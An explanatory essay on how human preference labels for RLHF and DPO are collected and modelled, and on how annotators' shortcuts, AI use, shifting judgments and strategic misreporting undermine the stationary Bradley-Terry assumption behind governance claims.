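# Strategic and Changing Annotators: Why Stationary Models of Preference Labels May Not Support Governance Guarantees

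## How preference labels are collected and what a stationary label model assumes

A preference label is a recorded judgment that one output of an AI model is better than another for the same prompt. Developers of language models collect many such labels because a good answer is often easier to recognise than to specify. For example, most people can tell which of two replies is more tactful, though few could write down a rule for tact. The annotators may be paid contractors, crowd workers or users who click on the reply they prefer.

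To learn from the labels, a developer needs a label model, a statistical assumption about how people's underlying preferences produce labels. The usual label model is stationary, meaning that the probability of each label does not depend on when the annotator gives it or on how the developer collects and uses it. People may not behave this way. They adapt to pay and quality checks, they may answer tactically if they care how the trained AI will behave, and their standards change with their society, which AI is now changing. How much this matters depends on what the developer does with the labels and what it later claims based on them.

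### One comparison, from prompt to trained system

Suppose a prompt asks whether two common medicines are safe to take together. The model writes output A, which is short and includes a warning, and output B, which is longer and more confident. An annotator reads both and marks a preference on a scale. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025, last revised November 2026), describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and eight-point scales that force a choice. Even with the finer scale, developers have commonly reduced the answer to "A" or "B" before training. The resulting row of data contains the prompt, the chosen output and the rejected one.

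Most of the work behind that row is commercial. In the typical contract that Lambert describes, the developer and a data vendor agree on long written instructions, and the vendor then delivers a batch of labels each week for about six weeks. The first weeks are used for calibration, and the developer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. A small contract costs around $500,000. Labels also come from products, as when ChatGPT shows a user two replies and asks which is better.

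AI judges now supply some of the labels that people used to give, but the leading developers do not publish the proportion. People still provide labels too. Anthropic states in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that workers on data platforms help to improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks. An AI judge trained on human labels can also inherit their errors.

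In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses the rows to train a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an output into a single number, the score. Training pushes the score of each chosen output above the score of the rejected one. The AI system then writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the system's starting point. The annotator's click on the medicine question therefore affects scores on many prompts that no annotator saw.

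Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation briefly. The RLHF objective (a high score, minus a penalty of strength β for leaving the starting model) has an exact solution. In the ideal system, the probability of an output y is its probability under the starting model multiplied by e^(score/β), up to a constant that makes the probabilities add to one. Solving for the score gives

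```
r(x, y) = β log[ π(y given x) / π_start(y given x) ] + β log Z(x)
```

where x is the prompt, π is the trained system and Z(x) is the constant. Z(x) is the same for both outputs of a comparison, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The developer can therefore put the log-ratio wherever the score difference would have stood, and train the system on the labels directly. DPO removes the reward model but keeps the label model, so any fault in the label model carries over. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, class standard RLHF and DPO alike as stationary for this reason.

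### The Bradley-Terry model and its error rate

Both methods normally use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers A to B is a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

```
P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))
```

If the two scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same number to every score leaves these chances unchanged, so the scores have no zero point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the formula as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process, not as a claim that human values are single numbers. The score stands for whatever the annotators were responding to on the kinds of prompts they saw.

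Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the observed labels most probable. Suppose 100 annotators compare A with B and 73 choose A. The score gap that makes this result most probable is log(73/27), or 0.99. A real dataset has very few labels per pair, so the reward model has to share information across pairs, but developers fit it the same way. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) explains that if the labels are independent draws from one distribution, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the single labels. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each label contributes a loss of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). The loss for a label is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen output 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the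 chosen output 1 point below.

The error of such a fit shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, so halving the error takes four times as many labels. Each label deviates randomly from its expected value, and independent deviations partly cancel. Their sum typically grows only like √n, so their average shrinks like √n/n = 1/√n. In the example with a true gap of 1, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.23 with 100 labels, 0.11 with 400 and 0.02 with 10,000.

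Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a general version for reward models whose score is a weighted sum of d known features. With probability at least 1 − δ,

```
error ≤ C × √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n )
```

The constant C rises steeply with the largest score gap the model allows, because near-unanimous comparisons carry little information about the size of the gap. The error is also weighted by how well the dataset covers the outputs being compared, so differences between outputs it does not cover add almost nothing to the error.

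That last detail matters even when every label is honest. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible outputs in which a system that picks the highest fitted score falls short of the best choice by at least 0.1 on average, however many labels it has. A cautious variant, which lowers the scores of outputs that the data barely cover, recovers the 1/√n rate. The proof also assumes one true set of weights, prompts drawn from one fixed distribution, and annotators whose answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.

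### What "the labels are a sample" takes for granted

These conditions matter most when a developer makes a governance guarantee, which is a claim about a model's behaviour or legitimacy that rests on preference labels and is addressed to a regulator, an auditor or the public. A developer might tell a regulator that people prefer the new model's answers on medicines to the old model's 73% of the time. The regulator will take this as a statement about people's real and current preferences, but the 1/√n rate does not justify that reading.

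To see what does, it helps to write the chance of a label with nothing assumed away. It could depend on the prompt x and the two outputs, but also on who the annotator is (h), the time (t), the conditions of collection such as instructions, interface and pay (c), and the models the annotator has been living with (m):

```
P(label says A) = q(x, A, B; h, t, c, m)
```

The Bradley-Terry model instead applies the logistic function to r(x, A) − r(x, B) and leaves out h, t, c and m. Leaving them out and interpreting r as what people want requires five assumptions: that each annotator has a preference, reports it honestly, keeps it over time, comes from an unchanged population, and is unaffected by how the developer asks or by the AI model.

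Using r assumes that annotators **have a preference**, since a fitted score means something only if there was a judgment behind the click. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for annotators who had scored the same or very similar material more than once in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. The same person's scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 20% of such pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful than the rest did, and dropping high-inconsistency annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, so the inconsistency did not simply average out.

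These were ratings of single items, and side-by-side choices may well be steadier. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably reflect stable preferences. They worry about value-laden questions, which are also the ones a regulator is likely to ask about. A stationary label model does not rule out labels that reflect no stable preference, because an annotator who chose every label by flipping a coin would also be stationary.

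The assumption of **honest reporting** is harder to spot in the formula because the judgment and the recorded label are the same variable. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining many people's preferences, lists strategic choice among the reasons why behaviour may not reveal preference, and notes that annotators who expect to gain from certain patterns of answers may supply them. If the true gap is again 1, but one label in ten comes from someone who always picks B to push the model that way, the share choosing A falls from 73% to 66% and the estimated gap settles at 0.65. Collecting more labels makes the developer more confident in this wrong estimate.

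The label model has no time variable t, so it assumes **the preference stays the same over time**. Suppose the true gap between A and B is 1 during the first half of a collection period and 0 during the second. About 62% of the pooled labels favour A, which gives a fitted gap of 0.47. With 10,000 labels the standard error is about 0.02, so the estimate looks precise even though it describes neither period. Son and colleagues point out that a stationary method treats such change as label noise and gives outdated labels the same weight as new ones. Their alternative lets the score depend on time.

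**An unchanged population** is a separate assumption, because the mix of annotators can change while every individual stays the same. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li et al., 2025) defines the quantity behind a label as the chance that an annotator h, drawn at random from a population p(h), would prefer B. This is an average over annotators, so it depends on who is in the population. If 80% of one group and 40% of another prefer B, an even mix gives 60% and a four-to-one mix favoring the first group gives 72%, even though nobody has changed their mind. A developer that switches vendors between two batches could see a shift of that size and mistake it for a change in the model. Annotators disagree often enough to make this a practical concern. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) cites agreement rates of 63%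 to 77%, both between annotators and between annotators and researchers.

**Being unaffected by the asking and by the model** covers both c and m, and is probably the least realistic of the five. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes preference data as judgments made under instructions, cultural context and time pressure. In the contract described above, the developer and the vendor spend the first weeks refining the method, so annotators may be answering slightly different questions in week one and week five. Lambert lists as open questions how repetitive labelling shifts an annotator's preferences and whether professional annotators follow their instructions or their own values.

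Developers prefer to collect labels on outputs from their latest model because those labels train it better. The formula allows for this as long as the model affects only which outputs the annotator sees. But if months of reading the model's prose also change what the annotator likes, then r depends on the model it is being used to train. The product over independent labels also fails, because earlier labels shaped the model that influenced the later ones.

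In 2023, Casper and colleagues had already listed preferences that "evolve over time" among RLHF's open problems. They placed them under a heading they classed as fundamental, meaning that a full solution would no longer be a form of RLHF, though they called this classification marginal because better modelling could help. They also described the usual model of feedback, in which a label is a function of one human, one example and random noise, and proposed a fuller model with many humans and a separate context for each label.

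The fuller model is more accurate, but nobody could fit it to data without further assumptions. If every label has its own context, each label may have a different probability, and developers can't estimate those probabilities by averaging labels. A developer who gives up the stationary model therefore has to assume something else, such as that preferences change only by a limited amount or that annotators have a reason to answer truthfully.

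## How annotators adapt to the task, the pay and the quality checks

To improve on the stationary label model, a developer has to know how labels change in practice. Some annotators change their answers on purpose, because a shortcut saves time or because reviewers approve of certain answers. Many others try to answer well, but their judgments depend on the wording of the question, the items they saw just before and perhaps their state of mind. The evidence is uneven, and much of it comes from academic surveys and laboratory tasks because AI developers publish little about how their own annotators behave.

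### The gain from a shortcut and the risk of detection

Suppose an annotator earns a fixed sum for each comparison. Careful reading takes several minutes, while skimming or asking a chatbot takes less. For someone who cares only about money, the shortcut is worth taking when

```
value of the time saved > chance of detection × loss if detected
```

Respondents to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week. At that wage, a shortcut that saves four minutes is worth $1. An annotator dismissed with four weeks of work left would lose about $1,740, so a 0.06% chance of detection per task is enough to make the expected loss larger than the gain. On the last day of the contract, with about $90 still to earn, the chance would have to be about 1.1%.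 The same spot checks therefore deter less as a contract runs out, unless a dismissed annotator also loses future contracts. If annotators respond to this, the probability of a label depends on when the developer collects it, which a stationary label model rules out.

Employers can also push annotators towards shortcuts without meaning to. More than half of the surveyed workers who had an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. A union that campaigns on these conditions helped to run the survey, so its respondents may be less satisfied than most. Still, even an honest worker has a reason to cut corners when the allotted time is too short for careful work.

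Some annotators use AI to do their work despite the risk of dismissal. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media on contractors who help to improve OpenAI's models, some by rating and criticising ChatGPT's replies. According to an internal document, some projects had more than ten thousand contractors. One contractor told Cox that colleagues use AI "all the time" and that it is the surest way to lose the job. Another, who had been dismissed for it, described needing "a little boost" in work that brought no joy. Mercor, a company that had hired two of the contractors, said that its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one. Cox's account relies on a handful of anonymous contractors and some internal documents. It shows that the practice exists and that companies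 dismiss people for it, but it doesn't estimate how common the practice is.

Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked for several AI companies and either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Random choice saves effort, but picking the worst answer is an attempt to steer the model, and a check designed to catch laziness may miss it.

### How many crowd workers use AI

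Estimates of how many crowd workers use AI come from academic studies. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small tasks, used a language model when asked to summarise a text. Xu and Malkin (2026) report the newest measurement in *A Penny for Your Prompts*. They gave 250 people a short survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, and flagged likely AI users from copy-and-paste records and participants' own admissions. They flagged 8% of the 50 people who took the basic version on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers, and 84% of the 49 on MTurk.

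Both groups earned $15 an hour, and everyone had an approval rate above 98% on their platform, so neither pay nor track record can explain the gap. The MTurk figure may partly reflect organised activity, since 41% of MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses. Xu and Malkin had no independent record of who used AI, so their method could have flagged some honest people and missed some AI users.

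Attempts to reduce AI use show how people adapt. On Prolific, the number of participants flagged fell from four in 50 to none when participants were asked to answer without AI, a change too small to distinguish from chance. On MTurk, the estimated share of AI users fell to at least 27.5% when copy and paste was blocked. But 29% of the responses were now of very low quality, such as a bare "yes" to an open question or an answer about something else. Some workers had apparently switched from using AI to giving low-effort answers.

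Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, although this difference could be due to chance. Checks for unusually fast work may therefore miss AI use, yet the reviewers of OpenAI's contractors rely on them, and so do many academics. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, nine of whom admitted to using AI to fill in the survey. Of the 155, 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers, and 44 of those 100 had seen answers that they believed came from AI. Among these 44, 28 had treated fast completion as a sign of AI use, and six had kept the suspected answers in their data without any special treatment.

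These rates don't carry over directly to preference labels. A choice between A and B gives a reviewer very little to examine compared with the style of a written answer. One of Xu and Malkin's results suggests that inattention may be as serious a problem as AI use for such choices. Only 67% of suspected AI users passed a multiple-choice comprehension question, compared with 91% of the others, even though the leading chatbots answered it correctly. Xu and Malkin suspect that some participants used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest.

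When annotators use AI, their answers become more alike. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the suspected AI answers to one open question had an average similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.35 for the other answers. Asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, compared with only one of the other 153 participants.

### Answers that fit the check

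Annotators can also give false answers to the questions that decide who gets the work. Suppose a developer wants pharmacists to label replies about medicines, and 200 of 10,000 applicants are pharmacists. If just 3% of the others falsely claim to be pharmacists, 294 impostors will pass, making up about 60% of those who do. At the same rate of lying, the share of impostors is even larger for rarer specialisms.

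Direct questions about conduct have a similar weakness. Xu and Malkin asked all participants whether they had used AI and told them the answer would not affect their pay. Nobody on Prolific said yes, although the copy-and-paste records had flagged five of the 150 people there. In the basic MTurk survey, 19 people said yes, while 22 others whom the records had flagged said no. Some of the 19 may have been clicking at random, but a researcher would want to discard those answers too.

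Checks on finished work create a different incentive. If a reviewer scores annotators by how often they agree with the reviewer, their best strategy is to predict the reviewer's choice. If 60% of annotators prefer the short, cautious reply to the medicine question, but all of them have learned that reviewers favour longer replies and answer accordingly, the labels will unanimously favour the longer reply. The developer sees agreement rise from week to week and may conclude that the annotators are getting better at the task. That may be true if the reviewer is applying a sound guideline, but the developer cannot tell from the labels alone whether annotators are improving or conforming.

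The companies involved expect annotators to adapt. According to one document that Cox obtained, reviewers should not tell contractors why they suspect AI use, because contractors who know the signs can hide them more easily. This precaution is reasonable, but it also leaves honest annotators guessing what reviewers want. Economists have designed payment rules meant to make honest answers the most profitable, but these rules also depend on assumptions.

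### Labels with no settled preference behind them

Better incentives would not help an annotator who has no preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues, who showed how often people contradict themselves in repeated ratings, place responses on a spectrum by how much they reveal about a person's values. One end is the non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion but gives one because the task requires it. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people answered the same political questions almost at random when they were asked again months later.

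A constructed preference is further along the spectrum. A person forms it on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. It contains some information, but a different wording might have produced a different answer. A genuine preference, at the other end, stays much the same over time and when the question is reworded, and it predicts what the person does. Ghafouri and colleagues add a category for measurement artifacts, such as a rating from someone who misread the task.

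To tell these apart, they propose four tests of consistency. A researcher can repeat an item unchanged (called an anchor item), reword it, reverse the order of the two outputs, or compare answers to different items that involve the same value. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 project would add $250 to the cost. But if one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will look perfectly consistent. To discover this difference, a researcher has to interview them or compare response patterns across groups.

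Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first test to PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which one person gave identical replies from the same model ratings at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. Asked whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model, a chatbot gave a neutral reply that one person rated 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and later as evasive.

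These counts cover only inconsistent cases, so they do not show how common non-attitudes are overall. The classification also depended on the researchers' view of which subjects people can plausibly have preferences about. They judged that nobody has a real preference about a routine greeting, which helps explain why all 18 inconsistent cases with generic content were classified as non-attitudes.

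The rewording test used PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. Three pairs of prompts asked for essentially the same thing in different words, and the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One annotator rated two requests for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0. In four other pairs, one prompt was meant to be clearly worse, but annotators rated it as less harmful by more than 15 points 8% of the time. There were only seven pairs, so a different selection could easily change these percentages.

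The reversal of harm verdicts for 18.6% of prompts rests on a separate measure. Ghafouri and colleagues took each annotator's ratings within a theme and divided their variance by the variance expected if the same person's ratings were grouped at random:

```
inconsistency = variance within a theme / expected variance in random groups
```

A value near 1 means the theme made no difference to the person's ratings. The correlation between this value and an annotator's average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated votes by five annotators at a time. Compared with votes drawn from everyone, the majority flipped for 17 prompts when all five came from the more consistent half, and for 11 when all five came from the less consistent half. The 17 flips are about 11% of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms. The published 18.6% looks like both counts added together, so the effect of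 keeping only the more consistent half would be smaller than that figure.

Measuring consistency by the variance of a person's ratings within a theme may also partly capture how strict that person is. Suppose a theme includes both a request for bomb instructions and a question about the history of gunpowder. An annotator who sees a difference between the two and rates them 95 and 10 will look less consistent than one who rates both 90. This would help to explain why the "consistent" annotators found more harm. In that case, filtering would remove a more permissive point of view along with the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

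Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested people on side-by-side comparisons, which are closer to the usual labelling task. Fifty people on Prolific chose between pairs of AI replies and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants did not report 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised the reply they had rejected.

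The experiment weakens the common safeguard of asking annotators to justify their labels. People can produce a fluent justification for a choice they never made, so a justification does not prove that a preference lay behind the label. This does not mean that 91% of the choices were meaningless. The participants could no longer see the two replies side by side, and they had little reason to distrust the page. Some of their explanations matched the original choice, so they had retained something of it.

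### Judgments that shift during the work

Even an annotator with a clear opinion may apply it differently as the material changes. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), Levari and colleagues showed people a series of dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. For some participants, they gradually reduced the share of blue dots from half to about 6%. These participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Similarly, as threatening faces and unethical research proposals became rare, people began to judge milder cases as threatening or unethical. With the dots, people's judgments shifted even when the researchers warned them about the effect and paid them to resist it.

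A developer could easily recreate these conditions. As a model improves, its worst outputs disappear, and annotators who once marked only dangerous replies as harmful may start marking merely tactless ones. The reported rate of harm would then stay level even as the model became safer. Side-by-side comparisons should be less vulnerable, because a stricter standard makes both outputs look worse and can leave the difference between them unchanged. They lose that protection when the annotator must also say whether either output is acceptable. These predictions are extrapolations, since Levari and colleagues did not study the labelling of AI outputs.

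Working conditions might also change judgments. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose, as a hypothesis to be tested, that annotators under prolonged strain come to favour replies that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation. They draw mostly on evidence about content moderators, who see large amounts of violent and abusive material, and acknowledge that little is known about people who compare AI outputs.

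A small effect of strain on the labels could become a much larger effect on the trained system. Suppose that 20% of labels come from people under strain, and that strain raises their chance of choosing the more validating reply by 15 percentage points. The overall share choosing that reply then rises by 0.2 × 15, or 3 points. If the share started at 50%, the fitted score gap rises from 0 to 0.12. Training then multiplies the odds of the validating reply by e^(0.12/β), where β is again the penalty strength. With β at 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3. The starting figures are only illustrations, and the result assumes an ideally trained system.

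The hypothesis predicts that an annotator's preference for validating replies will grow as they see more distressing material, and that it will show up much more in prompts about loss or loneliness than in neutral ones. If labels stay stable over time after accounting for changes in topic, instructions and model version, the hypothesis loses support. Outsiders can look for the pattern in the models' replies, but testing the hypothesis directly requires records of what each annotator saw and when, which only developers and their vendors hold.

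### Teaching annotators to fit the label model

A developer can try to get people to choose in the way a label model assumes, instead of finding a model that fits them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple game in which a vehicle moves around a grid. It loses one point per move, and gains one per coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants watched pairs of short routes and chose the one they preferred in each pair.

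Two label models can predict different preferences for such a pair. In the partial-return model, people prefer the route that collects more points within the clip, while in the regret model they prefer the route whose moves come closest to the best possible play. If one vehicle picks up a coin while driving away from its destination and another heads straight for the destination, the partial-return model may predict a preference for the first, while the regret model predicts a preference for the second.

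When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues displayed one of these quantities next to each route, people's choices moved towards the corresponding model (about 40 people per group). Teaching people to calculate the quantity themselves had a similar effect (ten people per group). Changing only the question had a weaker effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices detectably towards partial return, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not move them detectably towards regret. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question designed to encourage one model produced a significant shift only towards another.

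The training did not always transfer to a second, unfamiliar game. People who had learned the partial-return rule applied it there too, but the labels of those who had learned the harder regret rule fitted the regret model no better than untrained people's labels did. Fatigue may have been the reason, since the regret-trained group reported more difficulty staying focused. The untrained group's labels were also already fairly close to the regret model, which left less room for improvement.

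This could improve the measurement or replace the thing being measured. The researchers could check in the game because they had taught everyone the scoring system, so they knew what an algorithm should recover from the labels. In most of the experiments, the algorithm recovered it better from the influenced group's labels. But a closer fit to the model did not always mean a better measurement. When people learned the partial-return rule and labelled routes in the same game, their labels fitted the model more closely but led to comparatively poor learned behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of the partial-return model, which can fail to identify the right scores.

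Language model developers usually have no scoring system to check labels against. A developer might train annotators to choose whichever reply contains more verifiable facts. Disagreement would fall, and the Bradley-Terry model might fit very well. But if the annotators would otherwise have cared about tact, the labels would no longer reflect that. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the developer claims. The labels could support a claim that the model follows a guideline on factual accuracy, but not a claim that people prefer its replies, because the developer told the annotators what to prefer.

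### What more annotators can average out

Independent mistakes partly cancel as the number of annotators grows, but they still make preferences look weaker than they are. Suppose 73% of attentive annotators prefer A, which corresponds to a score gap of 1, and 20% of the labels are random clicks. The recorded share preferring A is then 0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 50%, or 68%, and the fitted gap settles at about 0.78. With this kind of noise, collecting more labels can still confirm which output people prefer, but the estimate of how strongly they prefer it will remain too low.

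Developers may not notice when wrong labels weaken a reward model, because a standard test is accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model scores the preferred output higher, regardless of how much higher. Wu trained reward models on a public dataset after swapping the chosen and rejected outputs in some rows. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the two scores halved when about 16% of labels were swapped in a smaller model's training data and 33% in a larger one's. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. People are probably least sure about the pairs with narrow gaps, so their mistakes are likely to fall where they do the most damage.

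Errors that annotators share within a workplace are harder to remove. People who work for the same vendor may have the same managers, deadlines and run of distressing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula from survey statistics to show what this does to the effective number of annotators:

```
effective number = N / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)
```

N is the total number of annotators, n is the number in each group and ρ is the correlation between the labels of people in the same group. With 1,000 annotators split evenly among five vendors and a correlation of 0.1 within each vendor, the effective number is about 48. The standard error of a share near 50% is then 7.2 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 independent annotators. Hiring more people at the same five vendors could not reduce it below 7.1 points, but spreading the work over more vendors would. Nobody has published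 the real correlation for preference labels, so the 0.1 is only an example.

Adding annotators or vendors does not remove errors that all annotators share. Everyone on a project may read the same instructions, see the same improving model and have access to the same few chatbots. If people choose A half the time, a popular chatbot chooses A 80% of the time, and 30% of annotators submit the chatbot's choice as their own, then 59% of the project's labels will favor A, however large the project becomes.

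Methods that give more weight to reliable annotators can strengthen a shared error. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) assume that each comparison has one hidden true preference, though they describe this as a statistical device and not a claim that only one answer is correct. Their method estimates this preference and each annotator's accuracy from the pattern of agreement between annotators. It should work well against a lone careless annotator, whose answers match nobody else's. But if three out of five annotators consult the same chatbot, their answers will match, and the method will tend to treat the chatbot's choice as the true preference and rate the two people who read the outputs themselves as less accurate.

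## Annotators who misreport to steer the model

Some annotators care more about what the trained model will tell other people than about their pay. Stanford's *Aggregation* uses the term "nosy" for preferences about what others receive, such as not wanting anyone to see instructions for building a bomb. An annotator with strong views on a war or an election may have nosy preferences about how a chatbot describes it. Such preferences give annotators a reason to misreport, which means giving a label that differs from their own judgment because they expect to gain by it.

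### When a training method is strategyproof

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) borrow a standard of honesty from voting theory. In their model, each output has d features, each annotator has a weight for every feature, and an output's value to an annotator is the weighted sum of its features. Each annotator receives a fixed set of comparisons. Honest annotators' labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with their true weights, while strategic annotators pick false weights and label as if those were their own.

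A training method is strategyproof if, for every annotator and every set of false weights,

```
expected value to the annotator of the system trained on honest labels
    ≥ expected value to the annotator of the system trained on the misreport
```

Both sides of the inequality use the annotator's true weights, and it must hold whatever labels the other annotators give. Annotators can then answer honestly without guessing what anyone else will do. A weaker version, called ε-strategyproof, allows a gain of at most ε from misreporting.

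Kleine Buening and colleagues show with two annotators how a method can fail this test. We can illustrate their numbers with the earlier question about taking two medicines together, assuming that only confidence and caution matter. Annotator 1 cares only about confidence, with weights (1, 0), and annotator 2 cares only about caution, with weights (0, 1). Output A has features (1/2, 1/2). Output B is more confident and has no warning, so its features are (3/4, 0).

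| | Value to annotator 1 | Value to annotator 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Output B | 3/4 | 0 | 3/8 |

A developer that estimates both sets of weights and maximises the average chooses A. But annotator 1 can report (1, −1), pretending to dislike caution as much as they like confidence. Annotator 1's reported value for A then drops to 0, so the reported averages are 1/4 for A and 3/8 for B, and the developer chooses B. Annotator 1 gains 1/4, annotator 2 loses 1/2, and the true average falls from 1/2 to 3/8.

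The lie would be hard to spot in the labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotator 1 would choose B over A 56% of the time if honest and 68% of the time using the false weights.

This example applies to a method that estimates each annotator's weights separately, with enough data to do so perfectly. Kleine Buening and colleagues find the same weakness in MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to do as well as possible for whoever is worst off. If annotator 2 has weights (1/2, 1/2), honest reports again lead to A. If annotator 1 instead reports (1, −1), they appear to get nothing from A, and the method switches to B to help them.

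They also prove that a single strategic annotator can destroy nearly all the value of the trained system. Imagine 100 annotators who each put a weight of 0.01 on a feature that only output A has. One more annotator gets a tiny benefit from output B, which also has a feature that nobody values. By claiming to put a weight of 1 on that useless feature, this annotator can narrowly outweigh the 100 honest reports combined. The construction depends on letting one person report a weight 100 times as large as anyone else's. A developer could block it by putting all annotators on the same scale, but this would ignore real differences in how much people care.

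### Why pooled labels invite tactical answers

Ordinary reward modelling pools everyone's labels and fits one score per output, rather than estimating separate weights. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when annotators differ, the fitted scores rank the outputs by Borda count. In a Borda election, each voter ranks the candidates and gives each candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. With preference labels, an output's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred when compared with another output.

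This follows from how developers fit the scores. At the best fit, moving the score of any output y up or down would make the observed labels less probable. Leaving aside a small penalty on large scores, this means that

```
sum over rivals z of 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))
    = sum over rivals z of the share of labels preferring y to z
```

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for y, and it rises with the score r(y). An output that wins more often on average therefore gets a higher score. The proof assumes that labels are unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give any output any score.

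A known weakness of the Borda count is that voters can help their favourite by ranking its closest rival last. Suppose 51 of 100 annotators rank three replies in the order A, B, C and the other 49 rank them B, A, C. Everyone agrees that C is the worst, but three of the 49 then claim that C is better than A.

| Share of labels | Honest | With three misreports |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 51% | 51% |
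| A preferred to C | 100% | 97% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 100% |
| Average win rate of A | 75.5% | 74% |
| Average win rate of B | 74.5% | 74.5% |

B now has the higher score, even though a majority still prefers A in direct comparisons. An auditor who examined only the labels comparing A with B would find nothing wrong. The score gap shifts only from about 0.04 in favour of A to about 0.02 in favour of B, but RLHF amplifies this change. If the penalty strength β is 0.1, the odds of the trained system writing B instead of A rise by a factor of about 1.8.

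Annotators may even feel justified in misreporting, because a label doesn't record how much is at stake for them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but low-income students may miss information they need to afford college. A low-income student who understood this might mark down every reply that omits the grant, however good it was otherwise. Siththaranjan and colleagues inferred this incentive from voting theory and did not test whether annotators act on it.

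In practice, an annotator would struggle to predict the effect of a tactical label. *Aggregation* points out that the link to the Borda count may not hold if the developer shows some kinds of output more often than others, or if different groups of annotators label different pairs. An annotator also can't rank A below C unless the developer happens to show them that pair.

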